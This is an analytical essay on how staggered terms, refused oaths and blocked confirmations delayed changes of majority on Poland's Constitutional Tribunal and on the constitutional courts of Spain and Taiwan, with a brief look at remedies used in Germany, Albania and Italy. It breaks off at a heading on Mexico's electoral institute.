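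| Late February 2017 | Grzegorz Jędrejek replaces Andrzej Wróbel, who had resigned | 15 | 8 |

Control of the court changed in two stages. When Rzepliński's term ended on 19 December 2016, the judges met to propose candidates to succeed him as the court's president. Only six of the fifteen voted, as eight declined and one was on leave, but a new law set no minimum turnout. On 21 December Duda appointed Przyłębska, who allowed the three disputed judges to hear cases.

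That still left Law and Justice with seven of the fifteen judges. The party gained an eighth, and so a majority, only after Wróbel left for the Supreme Court in January 2017 and the Sejm elected his replacement in February. The actual delay was about fifteen months from November 2015, when the government took office.

The presidency of the Tribunal, however, gave control for many purposes. The president assigned judges to cases, and panels of five had decided both K 34/15 and K 35/15. A group with seven judges and the presidency could therefore win before a panel of five, though it might lose before the full court.

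### If the three October judges had sat

The scheduled delay depends on when the other terms ended. The table shows what would have happened if Hauser, Jakubecki and Ślebzak had taken their seats in November 2015, every judge had served a full term, and Law and Justice had filled each seat as it became vacant.

| Judge leaving | End of term | Law and Justice's total |
|---|---|---|
| Zbigniew Cieślak | December 2015 | 1 |
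| Teresa Liszcz | December 2015 | 2 |
| Mirosław Granat | April 2016 | 3 |
| Andrzej Rzepliński | December 2016 | 4 |
| Stanisław Biernat | June 2017 | 5 |
| Sławomira Wronkowska-Jaśkiewicz | May 2019 | 6 |
| Stanisław Rymar, Piotr Tuleja and Marek Zubik | 3 December 2019 | 9 |
| Małgorzata Pyziak-Szafnicka | January 2020 | 10 |
| Andrzej Wróbel | 2020 | 11 |
| Leon Kieres | July 2021 | 12 |
| Hauser, Jakubecki and Ślebzak | November 2024 | – |

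Law and Justice would have gone from six judges to nine on 3 December 2019, four years and about two weeks after taking office. Wróbel's early departure does not change the date, because with his seat the party would have had seven judges from May 2019 and would still have lacked an eighth until December. Counting Granat as a Law and Justice choice from the start does not change it either, because the party filled his seat in April 2016 anyway.

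Poland held another parliamentary election in October 2019, and the new Sejm first met on 12 November, three weeks before the terms of Rymar, Tuleja and Zubik ended. Under the rule in K 34/15, the new Sejm had the right to fill those seats. Law and Justice kept its majority, so it would have appointed its eighth judge then. If it had lost the election, it would have left office having appointed six judges, or seven counting Wróbel's seat. As on the nine-seat model board, one four-year term would not have been enough to appoint a majority.

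The value of the three seats can be measured by comparing who might have held the five that came free in late 2015.

| Holders of the five seats | Eighth Law and Justice judge, all terms served in full | The same, with Wróbel's resignation |
|---|---|---|
| Five Law and Justice judges | June 2017 | February 2017 |
| Three October judges, two Law and Justice judges | December 2019 | December 2019 |
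| Five October judges | January 2020 | December 2019 |

The top row, which includes the resignation, shows what happened. Compared with that, the three seats would have delayed a Law and Justice majority by two years and nine months. If Wróbel would have stayed on a court that had not changed hands, the delay would have been closer to two years and five months. In either case, taking the three seats let the party reach a majority within its first parliament.

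The calculation probably overstates how long the court would have stayed independent. Rzepliński's term would still have ended in December 2016, and Duda would still have appointed his successor as the court's president. Under the old rules, the eleven judges elected by earlier parliaments could have controlled the list of candidates, but Law and Justice could change those rules by statute, and did. A president sympathetic to the party could then have assigned cases to panels in ways that bypassed a majority opposed to it. The three seats would have denied the party a majority on the full court until late 2019, but not necessarily on every panel.

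### What the two extra seats cost

The bottom row of the table makes Civic Platform's decision look worse, because the two extra seats would have delayed Law and Justice's eighth judge by only about a month. If all five October judges had sat and everyone had served a full term, Law and Justice would have reached eight judges in January 2020, when Pyziak-Szafnicka left. With only the three valid judges, it would have reached eight on 3 December 2019. The difference is small because four other terms ended almost together that winter. Given Wróbel's resignation, the two extra seats would not have delayed the eighth judge at all.

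The two extra appointments had some value as insurance. With three October judges on the court, Law and Justice could have gained a majority before the 2019 election if two judges chosen by earlier parliaments left early, and one of them, Wróbel, did. Two more Civic Platform allies would have offset those departures. But the added protection was modest, because Civic Platform's side already had a large majority on the court.

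If Duda would have accepted three judges elected under the existing rules, Civic Platform's decision to elect five could have lost the whole two years and nine months of delay. Electing five gave him a real constitutional violation to object to, mixed three sound elections with two unsound ones, and made it easier to describe the second vote as a repair. Civic Platform's allies in civil society had warned it about those two seats four months earlier.

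Civic Platform's attempt to fill the two extra seats may also not have changed the outcome. After the Tribunal separated the three valid elections from the other two on 3 December, Duda could have sworn in three judges and kept both of the seats his party was entitled to, but he did not. The argument that an unfinished procedure lapses would have applied just as well to three judges as to five, and Piotrowicz's speech suggests that Duda's party mainly wanted to stop the court from blocking its programme. With a Sejm majority and a friendly president, it might have found another objection. Civic Platform did, however, give up the chance to make Duda refuse three judges whose election had no obvious flaw, in exchange for a month of extra delay.

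## Poland's Tribunal after its majority changed, 2017 to 2026

Law and Justice had chosen all fifteen judges of the Constitutional Tribunal by the time it lost its parliamentary majority in October 2023. Donald Tusk's coalition took office on 13 December 2023. If every judge had served a full term, the coalition would have had to wait until 30 January 2027 to choose its eighth judge and gain a majority. One resignation brought that date forward to September 2026. President Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice had backed, then refused to swear in five of the coalition's eight judges, and on 30 October 2026 the eight took control of the court without him.

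### A court chosen by one party

The terms of judges elected by earlier parliaments ended one by one after February 2017, and the last of these judges, Leon Kieres, left in July 2021. In October 2020 the Tribunal ruled by eleven votes to two against abortion for foetal abnormality, the ground for 1,074 of Poland's 1,110 legal abortions in 2019. A year later, at Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki's request, it reviewed parts of the European Union treaties and found them unconstitutional by twelve votes to two. These votes don't prove capture, because judges who shared the party's views might have voted this way without pressure, but either way the next government faced the same fifteen judges.

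The table shows when their terms were due to end as Tusk took office.

| Term due to end | Judges | Seats open to the coalition so far |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Mariusz Muszyński, Piotr Pszczółkowski, Julia Przyłębska | 3 |
| April 2025 | Zbigniew Jędrzejewski | 4 |
| December 2025 | Michał Warciński | 5 |
| June 2026 | Andrzej Zielonacki | 6 |
| 18 September 2026 | Justyn Piskorski | 7 |
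| 30 January 2027 | Jarosław Wyrembak | 8 |
| Spring 2028 | Wojciech Sych | 9 |
| December 2028 | Krystyna Pawłowicz, Stanisław Piotrowicz, Jakub Stelina | 12 |
| January 2029 | Rafał Wojciechowski | 13 |
| April 2029 | Bartłomiej Sochański | 14 |
| February 2031 | Bogdan Święczkowski | 15 |

The scheduled delay was three years and seven weeks. Evenly spaced terms would have made it more than four years, but Law and Justice had filled its first seats in quick succession, so those terms also ended close together. The delay was still more than twice the fifteen months Law and Justice had needed to gain its majority.

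Two deaths lengthened the coalition's wait to choose its eighth judge. Lech Morawski and Henryk Cioch, who held two of the three disputed seats from 2015, died in 2017. A replacement judge in Poland gets a full nine-year term, so their successors, Piskorski and Wyrembak, could stay until 2026 and 2027. If replacements only served out the unexpired term, as at the Federal Reserve, both seats would have come free in late 2024 and the coalition could have chosen its eighth judge in June 2026, seven months earlier.

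Pawłowicz resigned in December 2025, three years before the end of her term. By filling her seat, the coalition could reach eight judges when Piskorski left on 18 September 2026.

### Two years of ignoring the court

The coalition had no lawful way to dismiss the judges. The statute on the Tribunal's judges, the Sejm's *Ustawa z dnia 30 listopada 2016 r. o statusie sędziów Trybunału Konstytucyjnego* (2016), ends a term early only if the judge dies, resigns, receives a final conviction for an intentional crime, or loses a disciplinary case before other Tribunal judges. European Pravda's *How Poland opened a new "front" in the war* (2026) cites the judges' nine-year terms as one reason the 2023 election did not bring a complete change of power.

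The coalition stopped treating the Tribunal as a court. In March 2024 the Sejm resolved that Muszyński, Piskorski and Wyrembak were not judges, and the government stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings. By April 2026 Święczkowski, the Tribunal's president since December 2024, was demanding that the government publish 67 of them, according to TVP Info. The EU Court of Justice supported the coalition's position in December 2025, finding that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court because of the three disputed appointments of 2015 and the appointment of its president in 2016.

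Ignoring the Tribunal worked only against rulings on laws already in force, because refusing to publish a ruling could not enact a bill that still needed the president's signature. In 2024 the coalition passed a reform that would have required a three-fifths majority to elect a judge and made politicians wait four years before joining the Tribunal. President Duda sent it to the Tribunal instead of signing it. The Constitutional Tribunal's *Wyrok z dnia 29 lipca 2025 r. Sygn. akt Kp 3/24* (2025) lists a panel of eleven judges, the whole court at the time, including Piskorski and Wyrembak. The reform never took effect.

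The coalition also left vacant seats unfilled. According to XYZ's *Constitutional Tribunal at a crossroads*, it had trouble finding candidates willing to join a bench full of the previous government's appointees, and it began filling the seats only once six were vacant. Brussels Signal (2026) attributes this change to the prospect of a majority by the end of the year, as two more terms were about to expire.

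Waiting did not postpone that majority, because the eighth seat would have opened on the same day anyway, but it did give the president an excuse. Marcin Warchoł, a Law and Justice deputy, told XYZ that if the coalition had "appointed judges on time, the president would have had no choice." The previous president, from Warchoł's party, had refused five judges' oaths, which makes this doubtful, but electing judges one at a time would have been harder to attack than electing six at once. Święczkowski wrote in a letter to Tusk, which the Constitutional Tribunal (2026) published, that the Sejm had contradicted its own resolution by electing judges and had confirmed that the Tribunal was a working institution.

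### Eight judges elected, three sworn in

The Sejm elected six judges on 13 March 2026. President Nawrocki swore in two of them, Magdalena Bentkowska and Dariusz Szostek, on 1 April. The other four (Marcin Dziurda, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, Krystian Markiewicz and Maciej Taborowski) took their oaths in parliament on 9 April. *Poland's parliament plans to swear in judges after president's delay* (Harper, 2026) reported that Nawrocki's office had warned that such an oath would be invalid.

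In June the Sejm elected Sławomir Patyra to Zielonacki's seat, and Nawrocki accepted his oath. On 4 September it elected Maciej Berek to Piskorski's seat. Berek had been a minister until August, and Tusk had called him his "right-hand man", according to Notes from Poland's *Prime minister's "right-hand man" elected as Polish constitutional court judge* (2026). Nawrocki again refused to accept the oath, and Berek took it without him on 14 October.

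The coalition's blocked reform would have disqualified Berek. He received 226 votes, and the six judges elected in March received 236 or 237 each, all short of the 276 that make up three-fifths of a full Sejm. The coalition could argue that the reform was not law, but it had still chosen the kind of appointment it had promised to end.

By late September seven judges chosen under Law and Justice remained. If all eight newcomers had been able to sit, they would have outnumbered the seven by one. But the president had sworn in only three of them, so the older appointees were seven of the ten working judges. Refusing two oaths would have been enough to preserve their majority.

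### The argument over the oath

The coalition holds that the Sejm alone chooses the judges and that the oath is a ceremony. Jaraczewski (2026), in *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice*, calls the oath "a largely ceremonial act that completes their election". The president's side starts from the idea that the oath completes the election. Under the statute, a judge's service starts only after the oath. The judge takes it "wobec" the president, which can mean "before" or "towards". Warchoł argues that nobody can hear cases without taking the oath.

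Zbigniew Bogucki, the head of Nawrocki's office, defended the president's decision to take some oaths and refuse others by saying that only two of the six seats had become vacant since Nawrocki took office in August 2025 (300Polityka, 2026). This argument is weak because nothing in the constitution ties a vacancy to a particular president. The 2015 judgment on the disputed seats tied vacancies to the Sejm in office when they opened, and all six had opened under the current Sejm. According to Notes from Poland, many legal experts also replied that if two of the elections were valid, so were the other four. Law and Justice suspended one of its deputies, the lawyer Krzysztof Szczucki, for agreeing with them.

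The party's more substantial objection was to the procedure. Warchoł said the constitution requires the Sejm to elect judges individually, and that the coalition had submitted its nominations in bulk and shortened the time for considering them. But the six did not all receive the same number of votes, so deputies evidently did not approve a single list. Marcin Szwed of the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights pointed out that the Sejm's rules allow it to shorten the deadline and that no deputy objected, though he did not support the haste.

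According to I·CONnect, a constitutional law blog, Law and Justice deputies asked the Tribunal in February 2026 to review the president's duty to accept a judge's oath, a duty their own party had written into the 2016 statute. Notes from Poland (2026) reported that the Tribunal ruled in May that the president did not have to accept the oaths. This was the opposite of its 2015 ruling.

In June the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly also asked the Venice Commission for an opinion on the president's powers over the oath, according to the commission's *Poland* (2026). On 13 October the commission took the view that all eight judges were full members of the court. By then Święczkowski had for weeks or months kept the five unsworn judges from working.

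### The refusals of 2015 and 2026

| | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President | Andrzej Duda | Karol Nawrocki |
| Judges elected | 5, by a Sejm about to leave office | 8, by a Sejm in mid-term |
| Oaths refused | 5, including 3 judges with a valid claim | 5 |
| The Sejm after the refusal | On the president's side | Against the president |
| The Tribunal on the president's duty | He must take the oath without delay | He may refuse |
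| What became of the seats | The new Sejm elected other judges, whom Duda swore in | The judges took an oath in parliament and later entered the court |

Duda's refusal to swear in judges in 2015 moved seats from one party to the other because a Sejm majority allied with him was ready to fill them again. Nawrocki had no such majority, so he could only keep judges out. That was enough for his side, because with seats empty, the older appointees made up a larger share of the sitting judges.

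The Polish constitution gives the Sejm alone the power to choose the Tribunal's judges, but in practice the oath made the choice a joint decision with the president. If one official must perform a ceremony before a new member can take office, and has no deadline for doing so, a staggered seat still opens on schedule but is filled only when that official agrees.

The damage from a delayed oath depends on when the judge's term starts. Under the Tribunal's 2015 rule, it starts once the Sejm has elected the judge and the seat is free, so time spent waiting for the oath counts toward the nine years. President Nawrocki's term runs until August 2030. A judge elected in March 2026 and sworn in only by his successor would serve about four years and seven months. If terms started at the oath, the judge would serve all nine years, but the president could choose when the term ended. He could also undo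 the staggering by swearing in several judges on one day, so that their terms ended together.

### The takeover of 30 October

The eight judges entered the building on 30 October. Korwin-Piotrowska declared Święczkowski and the vice-president, Sochański, suspended for a month for obstructing the court's work. She then took charge under a rule that, according to Jaraczewski, makes the judge with the longest judicial experience acting head. Riot police held back protesters and stopped the two men from entering. Nawrocki, who had been on his way to Senegal, returned to Warsaw and clashed physically with Korwin-Piotrowska inside, according to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026).

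Święczkowski called the suspension a coup. It has an obvious legal weakness, because Korwin-Piotrowska was one of the five judges whose oaths the president had refused. Her power to suspend the head of the court depended on whether she was validly a judge, which the two sides disputed. The coalition replied that Święczkowski had created the problem by shutting out judges whom the Sejm had lawfully elected. Although the Helsinki Foundation had opposed Law and Justice's changes to the court, its Maciej Nowicki called the legal basis "doubtful" and said the police presence had inflamed both sides, according to ABC News' *What to know about the crisis around Poland's Constitutional Tribunal* (2026).

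The old appointees kept control for two years and ten and a half months after the change of government. The new coalition was willing to bypass the president and call in the police, but it did not act until six weeks after Piskorski's term ended, when it had an eighth judge.

### Eight judges and a quorum of ten

On 3 November Korwin-Piotrowska convened the general assembly, the meeting of all the judges, but only the eight came. A 2016 law requires two-thirds of "the general number" of judges to be present, which for a court of fifteen means ten.

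Rzeczpospolita's *10 lat temu Przyłębską na prezes TK wybrało tylko 6 sędziów* (2026) explains Patyra's argument that the quorum should be two-thirds of twelve judges. He excluded Święczkowski and Sochański, who were suspended, and Wyrembak, whose election he considered defective. That made the quorum eight, and the eight voted unanimously that they had it. The argument requires all three exclusions, because two-thirds of thirteen rounds up to nine. One of the eight had suspended Święczkowski and Sochański just four days earlier. Patyra's reading is hard to accept, because the quorum rule is meant to stop part of the court from acting alone.

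Law and Justice had accepted Przyłębska's appointment as the court's president in 2016 after only six judges voted, so it was in a weak position to complain. Stanisław Biernat, the court's vice-president at the time, argued that at least eight had to vote. The 2016 vote helps the coalition more politically than legally, because the law at the time set no minimum.

Neither camp could reach the quorum of ten on its own. The president recognised exactly ten judges, the seven older appointees and the three he had sworn in, so his side would have needed all of them to attend. The coalition will have nine judges if it fills Wyrembak's seat in early 2027, and the next judge's term ends in spring 2028, after the parliamentary election due in autumn 2027. On an ordinary reading of the quorum rule, six judges chosen under Law and Justice can therefore block the assembly for the rest of this parliament,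 even though the party's appointees have lost their majority among the elected judges.

The assembly can lift a judge's immunity from prosecution and confirm that a judge's term has ended early. The eight went ahead as if there were enough of them to act. On 10 November they moved some of the court president's powers to the judges as a group, and later that month the assembly lifted Święczkowski's and Sochański's immunity.

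On 26 November a disciplinary panel suspended Święczkowski for twelve months, according to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice* (2026). He rejects the decision as the work of "robed usurpers". The suspension does not free his seat, because his term as a judge runs until February 2031. Removing him permanently would require a final disciplinary ruling. The statute requires three judges for the first hearing and five different ones for an appeal, and another judge has to bring the charges. If the prosecuting judge cannot also sit on a panel, the process needs nine judges, and the coalition has eight.

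Wyrembak's position is stranger, because the court's new leadership has taken his name off its list of judges but the Sejm has not elected a replacement. In Rzeczpospolita's *Z listy sędziów TK zniknęło jedno nazwisko* (2026), the constitutional lawyer Marcin Wiącek approves of the removal but calls the delay inconsistent, since if Wyrembak is no longer a judge, the Sejm can fill his seat now. Another constitutional lawyer, Jacek Zaleśny, says Wyrembak is still a judge because none of the four legal grounds for ending a term applies. Szwed suspects that the coalition wants to avoid another refused oath.

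On 4 December the eight judges met again and adopted a rule that cases go to judges in alphabetical order unless there are written reasons for an exception. If they keep to it, the rule will limit a power that the court's presidents have had since 2016, and it will apply to the next president too. The two camps disagree on the size of the backlog. Korwin-Piotrowska counted 1,171 pending cases in early November, while Święczkowski says only 300 are actually awaiting a decision, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026).

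### Starting again with a new bench

Some on both sides now want to replace the whole court. Parties that took part in talks at the president's office agreed on a draft in November. The Stefan Batory Foundation, a Polish civic group, proposed a constitutional amendment that would end every current term and let the Sejm, the Senate and the president all choose judges. New judges would take the oath within seven days, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Powstał nowy plan resetu TK. Osiem artykułów zakończyłoby kryzys* (2026).

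A constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in the Sejm, so neither camp can pass one alone. Dividing the appointments among three authorities would help only while different parties controlled them, as the 2016 appointments to the Monetary Policy Council showed. New judges who start together will also leave together nine years later, unless the first judges get terms of different lengths.

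## Constitutional courts in Spain and Taiwan when replacements are blocked

In Spain and Taiwan, parties in parliament can refuse to approve a successor, whereas in Poland the president kept out some judges the Sejm had already elected. The effect of a refusal depends on whether judges stay on after their terms end. Spanish judges stay until they are replaced, which kept a conservative majority in place for seven extra months in 2022. Taiwanese justices leave on the day their terms end, and for most of 2025 too few remained to decide a case.

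### Spain's renewal by thirds

Spain's Constitutional Court has twelve judges with nine-year terms, and four seats come up for replacement every three years. Congress, the lower house, chooses one group of four and the Senate chooses another, each by a three-fifths majority of its members. The government picks two of the remaining four, and the General Council of the Judiciary, which handles judges' appointments and discipline, picks the other two.

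A government therefore never appoints a majority of the court by itself. Spaniards count the court's conservative and progressive judges according to who proposed each one. The three-fifths rule lets any party with a little over two-fifths of a chamber veto its appointments, so the conservative People's Party (PP) and the Socialists have usually divided the court seats that parliament fills between them. When they cannot agree, the renewal is late.

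| Who chooses the four judges | Terms ended | Successors took office | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | December 2007 | January 2011 | 3 years |
| Congress | November 2010 | July 2012 | 20 months |
| Government and judicial council | June 2013 | June 2013 | none |
| Senate | December 2016 | March 2017 | 3 months |
| Congress | November 2019 | November 2021 | 2 years |
| Government and judicial council | June 2022 | January 2023 | 7 months |
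| Senate | December 2025 | still open in early December 2026 | 12 months so far |

### Sánchez's wait for a new majority

Pedro Sánchez, a Socialist, became Spain's prime minister on 2 June 2018. Four years and seven months later, on 9 January 2023, four new judges turned the Constitutional Court's conservative majority into a progressive one of seven to four, with one seat empty.

The schedule accounts for 48 months of the delay. The first renewal under Sánchez, of seats chosen by Congress, was due in November 2019 and came two years late, but it brought in two judges from each camp and left the conservatives ahead by seven to five. The same deal made on time would have had the same result. The seats that could tip the balance were the government's own two, both held by conservatives, whose terms ended on 12 June 2022.

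The other seven months came from blocked appointments. The judicial council had to choose two judges in the same round, but its own term had expired in December 2018, and the PP would not agree on a new council until June 2024. In 2021 Sánchez's majority had tried to force an agreement by barring an expired council from making senior appointments, which also stopped it from choosing constitutional judges. Parliament lifted that part of the ban in late July 2022, so the government itself caused about six weeks of the delay. Conservative members of the council then delayed its choice until 27 December.

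During those seven months, holdover kept four judges in office after their terms had ended, three of them conservatives. Another conservative resigned that summer because of ill health, which left the conservatives with a majority of six to five. Without holdover, only the seven judges with unexpired terms would have remained, and the progressives would have had a majority of four to three.

On 19 December 2022 Spain's Constitutional Court voted six to five to block a Senate vote on amendments that would have lowered the majority the judicial council needed to choose judges for the court. All four judges with expired terms took part, and three were on the winning side. Two of those three held the seats the government was trying to fill, so they were in effect voting on how soon they would have to leave, but the court refused to exclude them.

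### Holding out for all four Senate seats

The current delay began in December 2025, when the terms of the four judges chosen by the Senate ended. One of them, the court's president, Cándido Conde-Pumpido, pressed the Senate to replace them, according to *Conde-Pumpido mete presión al Senado para renovar el Constitucional* (Rodríguez Corchado, 2026). Two of the four are progressives and two are conservatives, and progressives hold a seven-to-five majority on the court.

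Under the usual deal, each party would have replaced its own two judges and the balance would have stayed at seven to five against the conservatives. Holdover kept the same balance without a deal, so the PP lost no seats on the court by waiting. Pascual (2026) reported in *Los planes del PP en el Constitucional para lograr la mayoría* that the party planned to wait for the general election, win three-fifths of the Senate and name all four judges without the Socialists, which would have given conservatives a seven-to-five majority.

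The PP and the hard-right party Vox then shaped their election campaign around this number. According to *Las claves del pacto de PP y Vox para el Senado* (Barrionuevo, 2026), the PP withdrew its Senate candidates in three provinces and Vox in six, to concentrate the right's votes and reach three-fifths.

The PP won the election of 29 November 2026 and took 128 of the 209 Senate seats that voters fill directly. According to El Plural's *Solo seis asientos en el Senado impiden a PP y Vox controlar* (2026), the PP and Vox together fell six seats short of a three-fifths majority, which is 161 of the chamber's 267 seats. Regional parliaments appoint the other 58 senators, and many regions vote in May 2027. The right may still gain the six seats then without winning over other parties, which gives the PP a reason to keep waiting.

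If the parties go back to sharing seats equally, the majority could next change in June 2031, when the government's two seats come up for renewal. A government formed this winter would wait about four and a half years, much as Sánchez did, and would have to win another election before then.

Monforte Jaén (2026), in *El PP traslada al Constitucional la estrategia del bloqueo*, compares the PP's conduct with its long refusal to renew the judicial council, and argues that the Senate's president has a duty to start the process. The criticism about the duty is fair, but a three-fifths rule does not oblige a party to share seats it could win outright, and it would have allowed the Socialists to refuse to share seats too.

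### Seven empty seats in Taiwan

The president nominates the fifteen justices of Taiwan's Constitutional Court, and the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, confirms them for eight-year terms. The terms are staggered, but in uneven batches of seven, four and four. Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) was president for eight years, as long as a justice's term, and chose all fifteen.

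The batch of seven, including the chief justice and the deputy, left on 31 October 2024. Tsai's successor, Lai Ching-te, also of the DPP, had taken office that May. If the legislature had confirmed his nominees, he would have appointed seven of the fifteen justices within months, one short of a majority.

Taiwan's legislature rejected all seven of President Lai's nominees to the Constitutional Court on 24 December 2024 and another seven on 25 July 2025. A nominee needs 57 of the 113 votes. Lai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) had 51 seats, while the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and two independent allies had 54 and the Taiwan People's Party (TPP) had eight, according to Taipei Times (2025). The opposition called the nominees biased. The DPP also decided unanimously to oppose one nominee in the first round, whom the TPP supported, and several DPP legislators voted against two others in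 the second.

Despite the empty seats, the court could still rule with its eight remaining justices. The existing law required two-thirds of the sitting justices to be present and a majority of the sitting justices to agree, so six had to be present and five had to agree. On 20 December 2024 the legislature replaced these proportions with fixed numbers. From 25 January 2025, ten justices, two more than the court had, were required to take part in any judgment, and nine had to agree before the court could strike down a law.

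Kuo (2026), in *Judicial Bootstrapping or Constitutional Hardball*, shows that the new thresholds made it harder to strike down a law than to uphold one. Upholding a law still took only a majority of the sitting justices, provided ten were present, and the court could dismiss petitions with fewer than ten. Confirming two nominees would have restored the quorum, but any two of those ten justices could then have stopped the court from striking down a law.

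Kuo calls the amendment and the rejections retaliation, and the timing supports this reading. On 20 September 2024 the court made death sentences very hard to impose, and five days later a legislator introduced the bill. In October the court struck down much of a law that had widened the legislature's powers of investigation. Some supporters of the amendment argued that judgments would have more legitimacy if more justices took part. That is a reasonable aim for a full court, but it is hard to believe it was the amendment's main purpose, because the same majority refused to fill the court's vacancies four days after passing it.

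### A ruling by five justices

DPP legislators asked the court to review the amendment that had disabled it. The legislature had not changed the rule for accepting cases, so the justices could still accept new ones. They accepted this one in May 2025 but could not agree on whether they were allowed to decide it.

Hsu (2025) reported in *Op-ed* that three of the eight justices, Tsai Tsung-jen, Yang Hui-chin and Chu Fu-mei, held that the new quorum bound the court until it was lawfully removed. They stayed away, which left five justices, one fewer than even the old quorum required, so three justices were enough to stop the court under either law.

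On 19 December 2025, after a standstill of 328 days, the other five justices struck down the amendment anyway. According to Taipei Times (2025), they found "obvious and significant defects" in how the legislature had passed the amendment, and a breach of the separation of powers. To reach a quorum, four of the five treated the absent justices as if disqualified from the case, which reduced the number of sitting justices to five, all of them present.

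That step is the weakest part of the ruling, because a justice who refuses to attend has not lost the right to sit. The Polish judges' decision in November 2026 to leave three colleagues out of the quorum has the same flaw. But the five justices faced a real problem, because if the amendment bound the court, no court could review it, and the legislature could keep it in force by refusing to confirm new justices.

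The three absent justices declared the judgment void. Taiwan's Constitutional Law Society denounced it, while more than 1,000 academics and lawyers signed a petition supporting it. The KMT filed criminal complaints against the five justices who issued it. The same president had appointed all eight justices, so who appointed them does not explain the split.

The fifth justice, Tsai Tsai-chen, agreed that the court could act but held that the absent justices still counted. In her view, the quorum could fall to five in an emergency, but a judgment still needed five votes, a majority of eight. On 8 May 2026, the five decided a case by four votes to one, with Tsai dissenting. By her reasoning, the judgment was invalid (Kuo, 2026, *Standing Accused by (Some) Justices Themselves, Again*). Under her rule, all five must now agree, so any one of them can prevent a valid judgment.

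The court had issued four judgments in 2026 by that date, all on technical matters that drew little public interest. Kuo thinks it wise for the court to avoid political cases until the vacancies are filled. If the court is avoiding them, it has resumed issuing judgments but is deciding few of the kind of cases that brought it into conflict with the legislature.

Lai had not submitted a third list of grand justice nominees by late May 2026. In Focus Taiwan's *Lawmaker, Presidential Office chief clash over grand justice vacancies* (2026), a KMT legislator argues that the constitution obliges Lai to keep nominating, and Lai's chief aide asks why he should send more people to be rejected. Focus Taiwan's *KMT, TPP legislators reject all 27 of Lai's Control Yuan nominees* (2026) reports that the legislature has since rejected three nominees to the Central Election Commission, for the second time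 in 2026, and all 27 nominees to the Control Yuan, the government watchdog.

Four more justices leave in September 2027, according to JURIST's *Taiwan dispatch* (2026). The four who remain would be Tsai Tsai-chen, Chu Fu-mei and two of the justices who signed the majority's reasoning. If Chu does not participate, three justices will be left to run the court, which has fifteen seats.

The standstill may already have lowered Taiwan's rating for judicial independence. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that rates democracies, cut the score from 0.739 for 2024 to 0.673 for 2025. It gave no specific reason, but the justice ministry blamed the court's long closure, according to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site.

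### Who gains from an expired seat

The table compares what happened in each country with what the opposite rule would have produced.

| | Rule for an expired term | Result | Result under the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, late 2022 | The judge stays | Conservatives lead 6 to 5 | Progressives lead 4 to 3 |
| Taiwan, 2025 | The justice leaves | 8 justices, unable to rule | 15 justices, all chosen by Tsai Ing-wen |

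In both cases, the side that refused to agree would have been worse off for refusing under the other country's rule. Spanish conservatives would have lost their majority in June 2022 if justices had to leave when their terms ended. If Taiwan's justices had stayed until they were replaced, the opposition would have faced the same fifteen who had just ruled against it, and would have had good reason to confirm some new ones.

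Holdover would not have ended the stalemate in Taiwan, though, because it would have shifted the incentive to prolong it from the legislature to Lai. With fifteen friendly justices in place, he could have kept the old bench by nominating people he knew the legislature would reject. Whether justices leave or stay when their terms expire determines which side can tolerate a delay, and one side usually can in either case.

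Under holdover, the court keeps hearing cases, and the delay harms whoever won the right to appoint. When seats are left empty, the delay harms anyone who needs a ruling too. Vacancies can also favour those who made the earlier appointments, as they did in Poland in 2026. Holdover does not guarantee a working body either, since the US Federal Election Commission lost its quorum even though its members can hold over.

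For a court that must stay open, holdover is the safer choice. Its weakness is that nothing brings it to an end.

### Deadlines and default appointers

In July 2022, Spain passed a law that let the judicial council choose its two constitutional judges and set a deadline of 13 September for doing so. The council missed the deadline by fifteen weeks but faced no consequences, because the law didn't specify any.

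A 2010 reform in Spain deducts any delay in appointing judges from the successors' terms, so a judge who arrives two years late serves seven years instead of nine. This preserves the staggered schedule but has done little to speed up appointments, as four of the five renewals that fell due after the reform were late. The new judge bears the penalty, while the parties that caused the delay lose only part of their appointee's time on the court.

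A default appointer is a person or body that gains the power to fill a seat when the usual appointer fails to. Germany added one in December 2024. Each house of its parliament elects half of the Federal Constitutional Court by a two-thirds majority, and judges stay until their successors arrive. If one house leaves a seat unfilled for too long, the other may now fill it. In July 2025 the lower house called off a vote on three judges after a dispute over one candidate. It elected three in September, including a replacement for a judge whose term had ended ten months earlier. The other house never had to use its new power. That power may have encouraged agreement, but German parties had settled such disputes before without it.

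In Albania, if the president does not choose a constitutional court judge from a shortlist within thirty days, the top-ranked candidate automatically becomes a judge. In 2019 President Ilir Meta let the deadline pass for one seat, and Arta Vorpsi became a judge by default. Meta contested this, but she eventually took her seat. This is only one case, but it shows that a default can fill a seat when the appointing official does not.

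Vacancies can also force a deal on replacements if both sides need the court. Italian constitutional judges leave when their terms end, and the court needs at least eleven of its fifteen judges to sit. Parliament left one seat open for fifteen months, then filled it and three others in February 2025, when exactly eleven judges remained. Vacancies did not force a deal in Taiwan, because the court kept striking down the legislative majority's laws and the majority had little reason to want it working.

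Taiwan could amend its constitution to keep justices in office until they are replaced, or to name who appoints justices if the usual process is blocked. An amendment needs the support of three-quarters of the legislators who vote and then approval in a referendum, so the parties that now block appointments would have to agree to it. Speakers at a Taipei seminar in September 2026 advised against seeking an amendment and called for talks between the parties, according to Focus Taiwan's *Amending constitution won't solve Taiwan's political deadlock* (2026).

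## Mexico's National Electoral Institute

Mexico has a way to end a deadlock over appointments, which Spain and Taiwan lacked. New members of the National Electoral Institute (INE), which runs the country's elections, need the votes of two thirds of the deputies present. If the deputies cannot agree, they draw names by lot. The left-wing party Morena has governed since 1 December 2018. By March 2023, most of the institute's councillors had joined while Morena governed, but the party had chosen none of them alone. It first chose councillors alone in April 2026, and newspapers then began to report that it controlled the council.

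### Eleven votes and a box of names

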